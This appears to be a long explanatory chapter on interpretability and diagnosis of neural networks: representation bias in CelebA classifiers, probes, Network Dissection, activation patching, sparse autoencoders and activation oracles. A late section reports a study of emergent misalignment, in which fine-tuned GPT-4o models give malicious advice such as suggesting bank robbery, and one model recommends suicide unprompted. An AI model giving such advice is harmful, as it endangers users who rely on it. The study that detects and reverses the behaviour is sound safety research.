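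Suppose a layer has only three activations, and the weight vectors on one image are (3, 4, 0) for "smiling" and (4, 3, 0) for "black hair". Their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0 = 24, and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For attributes that are "not related", the expected mean cosine is about 0, so if other images give similar values, the pair is well past both thresholds and counts as a failure mode. The network uses evidence for a smile as evidence for black hair, so it should do badly on people who have only one of the two. The method predicts errors in whichever of these groups is rarer in the training data, perhaps unsmiling people with black hair.

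A network could instead have a blind spot, meaning that it failed to learn a relationship between two attributes. Suppose the vectors for "heavy make-up" and "attractive" were (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5), which have a cosine of 0. If people had labelled the pair as positively related, with an expected mean of 0.4, the network would have a blind spot for that pair.

### Low error rates from the wrong evidence

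Zhang and colleagues applied the method to an AlexNet they had trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. They labelled 597 of the 780 possible pairs of attributes, 549 of them as "not related". They trained a second network on the SUN Attribute database of 14,000 photographs of scenes. For this network, they used the 24 attributes with the most even split between yes and no, and labelled 146 pairs as positive or negative.

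On CelebA, the error rate for double chin was 4.5%, even lower than for lipstick, yet both were among the four attributes with the most biased representations.

The dataset helps explain how a network could label lipstick with a low error rate while relying on poor evidence. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports that 99% of the CelebA images labelled "wearing lipstick" are also labelled "female". Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, found a correlation of 0.802 between lipstick and heavy make-up, and of −0.789 between lipstick and the label "male". Since the lipstick and "male" labels both split the collection fairly evenly, a program that answered "lipstick" for every woman and "no lipstick" for every man would be right on almost nine faces in ten without using any information from the mouth.

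The low error rate for double chin is even less reassuring. According to *Class Rectification Hard Mining for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2017), CelebA has about 20 images without a double chin for every one with it. Always answering "no" would therefore give an error rate of 1/21, or about 4.8%, only slightly worse than the trained network's 4.5%.

Because the test images come from the same collection, only the exceptions, such as women without lipstick, can expose a network that relies on such a cue. Even if the network gets every exception wrong, its error rate can't rise above the share of exceptions in the test set, and a developer may attribute the errors to hard images. This is the reason to examine the representation directly.

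### Data bias and representation bias

Zhang and colleagues tested whether checking the labels for bias, without examining the network, would be enough. To do this, they biased the training data themselves. They drew ten pairs of attributes at random from each of two datasets, CelebA and SUN. For each pair, they deleted a fraction of the training images in which the two labels differed, such as men without an oval face and women with one. Deleting all of these images makes the two labels identical, so the network cannot learn from the training data to tell the attributes apart. They used four levels of deletion on CelebA and three on SUN, and trained 70 networks in all.

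The divergence usually fell as the researchers put the deleted images back, which is good evidence that the method responds to the bias it is meant to detect. But representation bias was not proportional to data bias. A small bias linking heavy make-up and pointy nose had a huge effect on the network, while a similar bias linking "male" and oval face had little, so counting labels would not have shown which pair mattered more.

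Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, offer an explanation that distinguishes how reliably a cue predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave a clue to the correct class. They calculated how much weight a statistically optimal classifier would give each clue. When the circle was the larger shape, a ResNet-18 network relied on its colour more than the optimal classifier would, even if the square's colour was the more reliable clue. In simpler networks, this excess was small when the network was linear, noticeable with a single hidden layer of nonlinear units, and larger as they added layers.

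*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rises with the correlation between cue and answer, so measuring availability in advance does not solve the problem. If there are several shortcuts, the measure can also miss one that the network learns later than another.

### Predicting where the network fails

A failure mode implies low accuracy on a particular group of images, so Zhang and colleagues could check it on test images. They compared the network's accuracy on images that had one of the two attribute values with its accuracy on images that had both. As a baseline, they predicted failures from the training labels alone. They took the rarest combination of labels for each pair of attributes and ranked the pairs by entropy, a measure of how evenly the combinations are spread.

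| Failure modes tested | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy in the failure modes | Fall (points) | Fall for the label-only baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, top 5 | 73.81% | 40.22% | 33.59 | 13.73 |
| CelebA, top 10 | 72.29% | 46.43% | 25.85 | 10.37 |
| CelebA, top 25 | 67.06% | 49.23% | 17.83 | 8.45 |
| SUN, top 40 | 68.65% | 38.98% | 29.68 | 27.47 |
| SUN, top 50 | 65.73% | 38.86% | 26.87 | 23.67 |

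The CelebA result is strong because accuracy fell to 40% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. This means something was misleading the network. The drop in accuracy also gets smaller further down the list, as expected if the divergence ranks failures by severity.

On SUN, the advantage over the baseline is only two or three points, possibly because a list of 40 or 50 failure modes covers a large share of the 146 labelled pairs. The two methods may therefore have picked many of the same ones. The baseline may also have been weak on CelebA. Zhang and colleagues write that it selected the pairs with the highest entropy, but entropy is highest when all the combinations are about equally common. Taken literally, this rule favours pairs with little imbalance, so it is poorly suited to finding rare combinations.

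Zhang and colleagues did not test the blind spots in this way, and it is less clear how anyone would. The highest divergence on SUN was 1.050, for a missing negative relationship between "foliage" and "man-made". If both distributions were bell curves of equal width, their means would be about 1.4 standard deviations apart. They blame the many training images that contain both, and recommend adding images with only one. But a street lined with trees does contain both, so the network may have been right not to treat one as evidence against the other.

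### Who decides what is related

The foliage example shows how much the diagnosis depends on the stated relationships. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking several people about each pair and leaving out any pair whose relationship is doubtful. They also point out that each attribute belongs to many pairs, so one bad label will not change its overall score much, though the label can still produce a false blind spot or failure mode for that pair.

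The five blind spots on CelebA illustrate the difficulty. Three are missing positive links between "attractive" and earrings, neckties and necklaces, so a network that ignored jewellery when judging attractiveness would count as faulty. The other two are missing negative links, between "chubby" and "oval face" and between "bangs" and "wearing hat".

The labels for some of these attributes are unreliable. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people label the same 1,000 images independently. They disagreed on lipstick for only 133 images, but on "attractive" for 377, "oval face" for 466 and "pointy nose" for 490. Had they each tossed a fair coin, they would have disagreed on about 500. "Pointy nose" is one of the attributes in the most sensitive pair of the biased-data experiment. If two people disagree this often about which faces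 are oval, it is hard to say what the right evidence for an oval face would be.

In the necktie case, what the network learned may even match its training data. Park and He sorted the CelebA attributes into groups that tend to occur together, and neckties fell into a group with facial hair and signs of ageing. They estimate that faces in this group are labelled "attractive" about 10% of the time if they are also labelled "male", and 6% of the time otherwise. For a group that includes youth, smiling and lipstick, the figures are 28% with the "male" label and 75% without it. These estimates don't isolate the effect of a necktie, but they give no reason to expect a strong positive link between neckties and the "attractive" label.

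The relationship between a pair of attributes may also vary from image to image. When Park and He trained separate models to predict the "attractive" label for women and for men, smiling generally counted towards the label in the women's model and against it in the men's. A network that had learned both patterns could have positive cosines on some images and negative ones on others. The mean might then be close to zero, and the method would report a blind spot even though the network had learned a more specific relationship than the label allowed for.

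Zhang and colleagues also discuss the problem of indirect relationships. The network may use rosy cheeks to recognise lipstick, because both often result from make-up. Neither "positive" nor "not related" is clearly the right label. Similarly, neckties are linked to moustaches only because both are linked to "male". Someone who thinks that a classifier should recognise a necktie from the neck alone can label necktie and moustache as "not related", and the method will then check whether the network treats them as unrelated. This flexibility is useful, but it means that the same network can pass one person's diagnosis and fail another's.

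### Weak points in the measurement

Even when the relationships are agreed, the method assumes that the network has learned most pairs well, because it takes the mean and spread of the expected distribution from that network. Suppose the network relied on the eyes for almost everything, so that the "not related" pairs had a mean cosine of 0.3. A faulty pair at 0.35 would then pass, and a sound pair at 0.05 could count as a blind spot. The risk is greater for labels with few examples, and only nine CelebA pairs, including black hair and blond hair, were labelled "definitely negative".

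Later evidence gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, checked a widely used ImageNet classifier on 26 classes. In every class, some of the units that mattered to the decision responded to background or spurious features, such as snow for "shovel". This doesn't refute the assumption, because a class can have one such unit and still be mostly sound, but it makes a network with widespread faults easy to imagine.

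The choice of layer also affects the comparison. Zhang and colleagues used the first convolutional layer because its feature maps have the highest resolution and locate the evidence most precisely. Filters in this layer detect little more than edges, so the comparison depends heavily on where those edges are. This works well for cropped faces, where hair and a smile are in different places, but less well for scenes, where foliage can be anywhere in the photograph. That may be another reason for the small margin on SUN. Relying on position could also exaggerate the link between two attributes whose evidence is rightly in the same place, such as lipstick and an open mouth.

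The weighted sum describes how the score responds to small changes in the activations. Covering a mouth is a large change, which may switch many units on or off and make the old weights irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is only a local description of a highly nonlinear network. Using all the training images helps, because a pattern that recurs across thousands of local descriptions is unlikely to be an accident. But editing the mouths in photographs tests more directly what the lipstick score depends on.

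Finally, the method can only find a shortcut through a conflict between two attributes, and the conflict doesn't show which of them the network recognises from the wrong evidence. If a network recognised lipstick from a photographer's watermark, and didn't use the watermark for any other attribute, every pair of attributes might look normal.

### Methods for present-day vision models

Models have changed since AlexNet, but the problem remains. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), a large study of models that link images with text, finds that the more complex the biases are, the further performance departs from the usual benefits of scale. It has also become less practical to state every relationship in advance. A classifier with 1,000 outputs has 499,500 pairs of outputs, and a model such as CLIP accepts any phrase as a category. No single method has replaced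 the 2018 method, and its successors differ mainly in where the expectations come from.

*Abstraction Alignment* compares a model with classifications that a field has already agreed on. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024) use hierarchies in which, for example, poppies and roses are both flowers, and add up the model's confidence at each level. A model that splits its confidence between a poppy and a rose is still confident that the image shows a flower, whereas one that splits it between a poppy and a red car has probably grouped things by colour. Most mistakes of the image classifier they studied did not follow the human hierarchy. The method uses the model's outputs as a stand-in for its representations, so it cannot locate the wrong evidence inside the network. The human hierarchy may also need correcting. When medical experts used the method to audit a set of hospital records, they also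 found known problems in the standard hierarchy of diseases.

SemanticLens, the tool that Dreyer and colleagues used, also has the user state expectations in advance, but as lists of concepts rather than pairs of outputs. For the class "ox", a user might list curved horns as valid evidence and palm trees as spurious. The tool collects the image patches that activate each unit most strongly and uses CLIP or a similar model to match them with the listed concepts. It also estimates how much each unit contributes to the decision. A person inspects any unit that matches nothing on either list, and may find a cue that the user didn't foresee. Dreyer and colleagues found that the classifier relied on carts, palm trees and Indian people to predict "ox". When they generated images that contained all of these but no ox, "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of the images.

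Other methods try to work without stated expectations. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) start from a network's mistakes on held-out images. They break the activations down into a few recurring concepts and, for each mistake, calculate the small change in activations that would help correct it. The network probably uses a concept as a shortcut if this change tends to switch the concept on when the network has missed a class, and off when it has wrongly reported that class. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, the concepts that scored high on this test were reliably backgrounds. The held-out images shared the bias of the training data, but the few exceptions among them were apparently enough to reveal it. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the known shortcut was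 gender, the suspicious concepts matched gender only loosely.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026) describe the closest current counterpart to the 2018 method in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They study vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They train a second network to approximate part of the transformer's computation with a few thousand concepts, and its weights show how strongly each concept feeds into another. A concept that feeds strongly into a class but rarely appears in images of that class is a suspected shortcut. Shortcuts identified this way included graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier work had also found. In a separate check on CLIP, removing the ten most important concepts for a class cut average accuracy from 60% to 22%, while removing random ones did not lower it.

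But the test for shortcuts needs images that show the cue without the class, or the class without the cue. If almost every freight car in the collection had graffiti, graffiti would count as proper evidence, and biased images would again hide the fault. Chen, Li and Peng combine three image collections to reduce this risk. They also concede that people still have to interpret the concepts, and that their map of connections does not fully capture cause and effect.

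Another option is to generate the missing images. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) give this task to a language model that can create and edit pictures, run them through the network and revise its hypothesis if the scores don't fit. The method needs no access to the network's internals. It found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. *SPELUNKA* (2026) also automates the search, using captions and language models to find unanticipated associations without labelled subgroups. Neither method requires anyone to specify in advance what should be related to what. But in tests with planted associations, Li and colleagues' agent did worse when the association ran against common patterns, as with an apron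 detector that favoured men. They think the language model's own biases are the likely reason.

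## Reading and changing a network's internal activity

A network can encode a property without using it. For example, the early layers of a lipstick classifier might pass on the background colour even if the lipstick score never depends on it. Researchers can find out what a network encodes by reading its internal activity, but to show that the output depends on an encoded property, they usually have to change that activity and see whether the output changes.

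### Probes

Probes are small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity without changing the network. If a probe works on new inputs, the activity must contain some information about the property. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) call their probes diagnostic classifiers. They used them because visualisation had left too many questions open.

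Researchers trained small recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, to work out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). The best of the networks whose activations they plotted had only 15 hidden units, so they could plot every unit. Two of the units changed sharply whenever the network had to switch between adding and subtracting. This was a useful clue, but nobody could inspect thousands of sums this way, and plots of single units would miss anything that several units encode together.

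Hupkes and colleagues therefore described two strategies the network might be following. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately, so after reading the 3 it would store −1, the value of the current bracket. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total of the whole sum, which at that point is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Each strategy implies a number at every step, and the researchers trained linear probes to predict those numbers from the hidden units. On 5,000 sums of nine numbers each, the probes' predictions correlated with the expected values at 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one.

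This result is much more definite than what the plots showed, and the test could have contradicted the hypothesis. It also exposed two mismatches with the hypothesis. The probes did badly on sums whose brackets nest to the right, which should be easy under the cumulative strategy, and the probes' values changed smoothly where the strategy implies sudden jumps. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the network only roughly approximates a running total.

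### Control tasks

A high score can also mean that the probe has learned the task by itself, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check this. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which label. The measure they propose is

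selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units had the highest accuracy, 97.3%, but it learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so that score is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe much worse at learning random labels and barely lowered its accuracy on real ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help.

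Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer probably makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps with both the real task and the control task.

Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, though it can be a noun or a verb, and argues that this makes the task a fairly trivial memory exercise that doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity contradicted other evidence. Its method, which gets the answers by prompting a language model, scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score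 on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore best treated as inconclusive, which is also how *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it.

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) lists this among the standing objections to probing. It also recommends comparing the probe's direction with random directions in the same activity as a second control.

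### Matching units with concepts

With a probe, a researcher chooses a property and looks for it anywhere in a layer, whereas with Network Dissection, they start from a single unit and look for the property that fits it best. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared convolutional filters with 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. They used images with labels marking the pixels that belong to each concept.

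For each filter, the method finds the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed across the whole collection. It enlarges the filter's feature map to the size of the image and marks every pixel above the threshold as active. It then calculates

overlap = (pixels that are active and show the concept) / (pixels that are active, show the concept, or both)

Suppose a filter has 100 active pixels, 150 pixels show a dog, and 50 pixels are in both groups. Together the groups contain 100 + 150 − 50 = 200 pixels, counting the shared pixels once, so the overlap is 50/200 = 0.25. The real calculation adds up the pixels over many images before dividing. Bau and colleagues count a filter as a detector for a concept if the overlap is above 0.04, and name it after the concept with the highest overlap.

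This cut-off is low. In the example, ten shared pixels would have been enough, so a "dog detector" could be active mostly on things other than dogs. But a much higher cut-off could reject a filter whose active pixels all fall on the concept. A filter is active at only 0.5% of positions by construction, so if the concept covers 5% of the pixels, even that filter's overlap can't be much above 0.1.

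Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the method's names for units. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, people accepted 71% of the method's names for interpretable units, compared with 91% of names that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The method's names did worse partly because it can only choose from its list. A unit that responds to something outside the list gets a low score or a misleading name. For example, the method labelled one unit "chequered" that people described as detecting windows.

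Bau and colleagues mixed the 256 units of a layer by a random rotation, so that each new unit was a weighted sum of the old ones. The network gives exactly the same outputs if the next layer undoes the rotation, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This is good evidence that the original units were unusually well aligned with human concepts. The rotated layer contains the same information, so the absence of a dog detector is no evidence that a network fails to encode dogs. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer paper on the method, describes the aim as turning qualitative visualisations into measurements. The method does this well, but the measurements don't establish whether the network relies on a detector.

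### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest way to find out whether a network uses a unit is ablation. Researchers replace the unit's activation with zero, its average value, or its value on an unrelated input, then measure how much the output changes.

Researchers can also ablate larger components in a language model. A transformer represents each word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer. Attention heads move information between words, and blocks of ordinary units, called MLPs, process each word separately. Both add their results to the list. At the end, the model converts the last word's list into a score, or logit, for every possible next word.

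Activation patching copies activity from one run of the network into another. As *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) explains, it requires a clean prompt that produces the behaviour of interest and a corrupted version that doesn't. With the clean prompt "The keys near the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt "The key near the cabinet", the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations. The next word should be "are".
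2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, where the next word should be "is".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one component with the stored value.
4. Check how far the output has moved back towards "are".

One can measure the output by subtracting the logit of "is" from the logit of "are". Suppose the difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching. A common way to express the result is

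effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

which here gives (2 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.8. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) interprets an effect near 1 as a sign that the component is sufficient to carry the information in question. A probe might have found the same information in a dozen places, most of which have no effect on the verb.

The corrupted prompt determines what the test measures. Changing "keys" to "key" isolates grammatical number, but changing it to "dog" also changes the noun itself, so either change could cause a large effect. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the evidence is strongest if patching a component restores the behaviour, ablating it destroys the behaviour, and both results hold on new prompts.

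### Backup pathways

Ablation often underestimates how much a component matters. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, another had a larger effect and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows how to calculate this compensation. If an attention head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct word, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The fall of 0.2 alone would understate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

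It is natural to picture a backup component that switches on when the main one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation. They studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true. In one of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single neuron carried about 53% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting such neurons, they changed the signal gradually, on a scale λ that runs from 1 (the normal signal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). The contribution of a component further along was close to a straight line:

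contribution = own + γλ

Suppose a component contributes 1 on its own and has a γ of −3. Normally its total contribution is 1 − 3 = −2, which works against the correct verdict. Without the main signal, it contributes 1. The component follows the same rule in both cases and has simply stopped opposing a signal that is no longer there, though it may seem to be compensating for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights. Of the 81 candidates they tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. They had selected the candidates for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion may be quite different elsewhere.

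This also explains why different kinds of ablation can give different results. Setting a neuron to zero may correspond to λ = 0.5 on one prompt and λ = −0.5 on another, depending on the neuron's usual values. Both count as "switching it off", but they remove different amounts of the signal. A small change after one ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component doesn't matter.

### Unnatural activity

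An intervention can also produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Copying or adding activity may put the network into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) raises the concern that results from such a state may not describe the network's normal behaviour. In the keys example, an artificial change might produce "are" through connections that are inactive when the network reads ordinary text.

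Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how easily this could go unnoticed. They added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts and became active only when an intervention pushed the later layers outside their normal range. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which interventions had succeeded because of them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in all.

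On prompts about "he" and "she", misleading interventions could not be reliably detected by measuring how far the changed activity lay from anything the network produces naturally. Two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the misleading interventions were slightly closer to natural activity than the others. Restricting every later unit to its natural range and measuring how much of the decision disappeared worked better, but this check was often unreliable when every unit stayed in its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

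Methods that search for the most effective change are especially vulnerable. Liu and Chen ran such a search on the models with hidden pathways. For the kinds of pathway that drove single units outside their range, 81% to 100% of the search's successes on the pronoun task came mainly through the pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their range, but in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one restricted search on a grammar task. Simple patching is probably safer than these searches, but the check can't detect every misleading result.

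Some studies control for general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that interventions at one position in the text changed the confidence a model expressed. The same interventions at the next position pushed the activity about as far from normal but had a markedly different effect on confidence. The first effect is therefore unlikely to be just the result of a large disturbance. The comparison doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that starts only from the first position.

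### Sparse autoencoders

Single units are often poor candidates for a diagnosis because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features, chosen from a much larger set. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the usual form, in which x is the list of activations and f is the list of feature strengths:

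f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line calculates how strongly each feature is present, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The second adds up the features' directions, weighted by these strengths, to give x̂, an approximation of the original activity x. The W's and b's are the autoencoder's weights and constants. Its training penalises both the difference between x and x̂ and the use of many features at once. The SAE in Kim and colleagues' study expands 3,584 activations into 16,384 features. In SAEs generally, fewer than 1% of features are usually active on a given input.

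The features have no names when training ends. To name one, researchers look at the texts that activate it most, or ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. Each feature also has a direction in the network's activity. In a method called steering, researchers add a multiple of that direction while the network runs and see how the output changes.

### The logit lens and activation oracles

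The logit lens applies a language model's final conversion step to the residual stream of an earlier layer. If the prompt is "The capital of France is", it may show that "Paris" already has the highest score halfway through the model. The method needs no training, but it only reads the model's activity, and later layers may still change or cancel the result. Ahmad and colleagues note that a related technique, which reads a component's direct contribution in the same way, becomes less reliable further from the final layer.

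An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, demonstrate one on a model trained to make users guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game. In the usual design, described in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), the oracle is a copy of the model under examination with some additional training. The researcher inserts the activations into its prompt at reserved positions, next to a written question. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training material combines conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and practice in predicting the text before or after the activations.

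Oracles are convenient because researchers don't have to decide in advance which property to probe for. But an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone, so a correct answer need not reveal anything about the model's internal processing. Oracles also give made-up answers, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) finds that the confidence stated in their answers is a poor guide to whether they are right. One remedy is to ask several times and keep only the answers that agree. An oracle may also never mention a concept that is present in the activations, so its failure to report a fault doesn't show that the fault is absent.

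*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a related method, the natural language autoencoder. One language model describes an activation in words and, as a check, another tries to recreate the activation from the description. A close match suggests that the description kept most of the information, though particular statements in it could still be false.

### A diagnosis of a misaligned language model

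In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to investigate a real and surprising fault. Earlier work had found that training GPT-4o on examples of insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. The researchers had chosen the bad training data deliberately, but it did not contain examples of such a wide range of bad behaviour.

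To find the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features. Ten of them stood out because they made the model give harmful answers while at most 10% of its answers were incoherent.

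The feature with the tenth-largest rise was the most powerful. The texts that activated it most were mainly quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour in the retrained models. This is strong evidence that the feature helps cause the misbehaviour, because the researchers could have found that only one of these interventions worked, or neither. But the feature is only part of the cause, since steering with it led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, which a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce.

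The rise in this feature also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others that the researchers examined. This is less impressive than a test on new models would be, because they had ranked the features using some of the same models. A more useful result is that the feature gave an earlier warning than the behavioural test when the researchers mixed good and bad training data. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

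A model misaligned by training on insecure code was surprisingly easy to repair. After retraining on 120 examples of secure code, it gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Retraining on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did. The health advice seems to have suppressed the misalignment on other subjects without fully removing the habit of writing insecure code.

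Other researchers have since found similar results in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues examined four open-weight models and raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% by steering with single features. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses the objection that the features might merely describe a model that has already become misaligned. It identifies persona directions before any harmful training and compares their effects with those of random directions.

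Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was favourable. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and had questions that reliably produced it, and the harmful training was brief, so its effects were likely to stand out. They also tried ranking the features using only the training data, not the test questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise their importance without knowing what to look for. The paper does report one fault that nobody had expected, though the evidence for it came from the model's answers rather than its internal activity. A version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted.

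### Faulty features and faulty descriptions

A diagnosis like this depends on the name researchers give a feature. Because there are many thousands of features, they usually have language models write the descriptions and other language models score them. A description may be bad because the SAE learned a feature with no coherent meaning, or because the language model explained the feature poorly. The remedies differ, since better prompts for the explainer won't help in the first case.

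DECODE, the system that Kim and colleagues built, helps people tell these cases apart. It shows them texts that activate a feature, together with descriptions from three language models and scores for each description. They assign the feature to one of five categories:

- Incoherent splitting: two features divide a single concept arbitrarily. One feature in the study responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had a feature of its own.
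- Noisy activation: the texts have no discernible pattern in common.
- Missed syntax: the descriptions omit a pattern in the form of the words, such as a shared prefix.
- Missed context: the descriptions omit a shared topic or tone.
- Well explained: the descriptions fit.

Incoherent splitting and noisy activation are faults of the SAE, and the two "missed" categories are faults of the explainer. The descriptions of the "sta" and "state" features could each look correct alone, so the fault was noticeable only when someone compared them.

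Three experts used DECODE on all 16,384 features of an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-9b. Each labelled a small number of features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Depending on the expert, 45% to 51% of the features were judged well explained, and noisy activation accounted for 84% to 89% of the faults. This suggests that improving the SAE would help far more than improving the explainers.

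Kim and colleagues checked this result against 233 features that a language model and one of the researchers had labelled more carefully. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. Automatic scores alone reached 0.36 and single experts 0.37 to 0.41, while the three experts together reached 0.62. The experts' own labels did fairly well, at 0.60 to 0.65, but the labels that the classifier had extended from them scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Since the classifier produced almost all the labels, the exact percentages are not very reliable, although the scores may understate its accuracy because the 233 features were harder than average. The agreement of all three experts on the most common fault is better evidence.

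More worryingly, the automatic scores classified 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well explained. A researcher who relied on these scores could easily base a diagnosis on a feature that doesn't correspond to anything in particular.

### Scans modelled on medicine

Jeong's *Model Medicine*, the proposal for a clinical science of AI models, combines several of these techniques in a tool called Neural MRI. Its five scans, named after brain imaging methods, cover the network's layout, the statistics of its weights, its activations on a prompt, the components that matter to the output, and unusual patterns of activity. Most of the measurements are standard, and Jeong presents the contribution as organising them into a diagnosis.

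It is hard to define a normal scan. Jeong compared three small language models and found that Gemma-2-2B spread its activity fairly evenly over its layers, while Llama-3.2-3B concentrated it in the first two MLP blocks. Either model would look abnormal if the other were the standard. Jeong's sensible answer is to compare a model with itself, for instance before and after additional training.

He then makes the stronger claim that a scan of a base model can predict the effects of instruction tuning, the training that turns it into an assistant. He gave each model the prompt "The capital of France is", then removed, doubled or otherwise altered one component at a time and counted how often the model's top answer changed.

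| Model | Base version: answer and changes | Tuned version: answer and changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | "a", 0 of 30 | "Paris", 8 of 24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | "Paris", 4 of 24 | "Paris", 2 of 24 |
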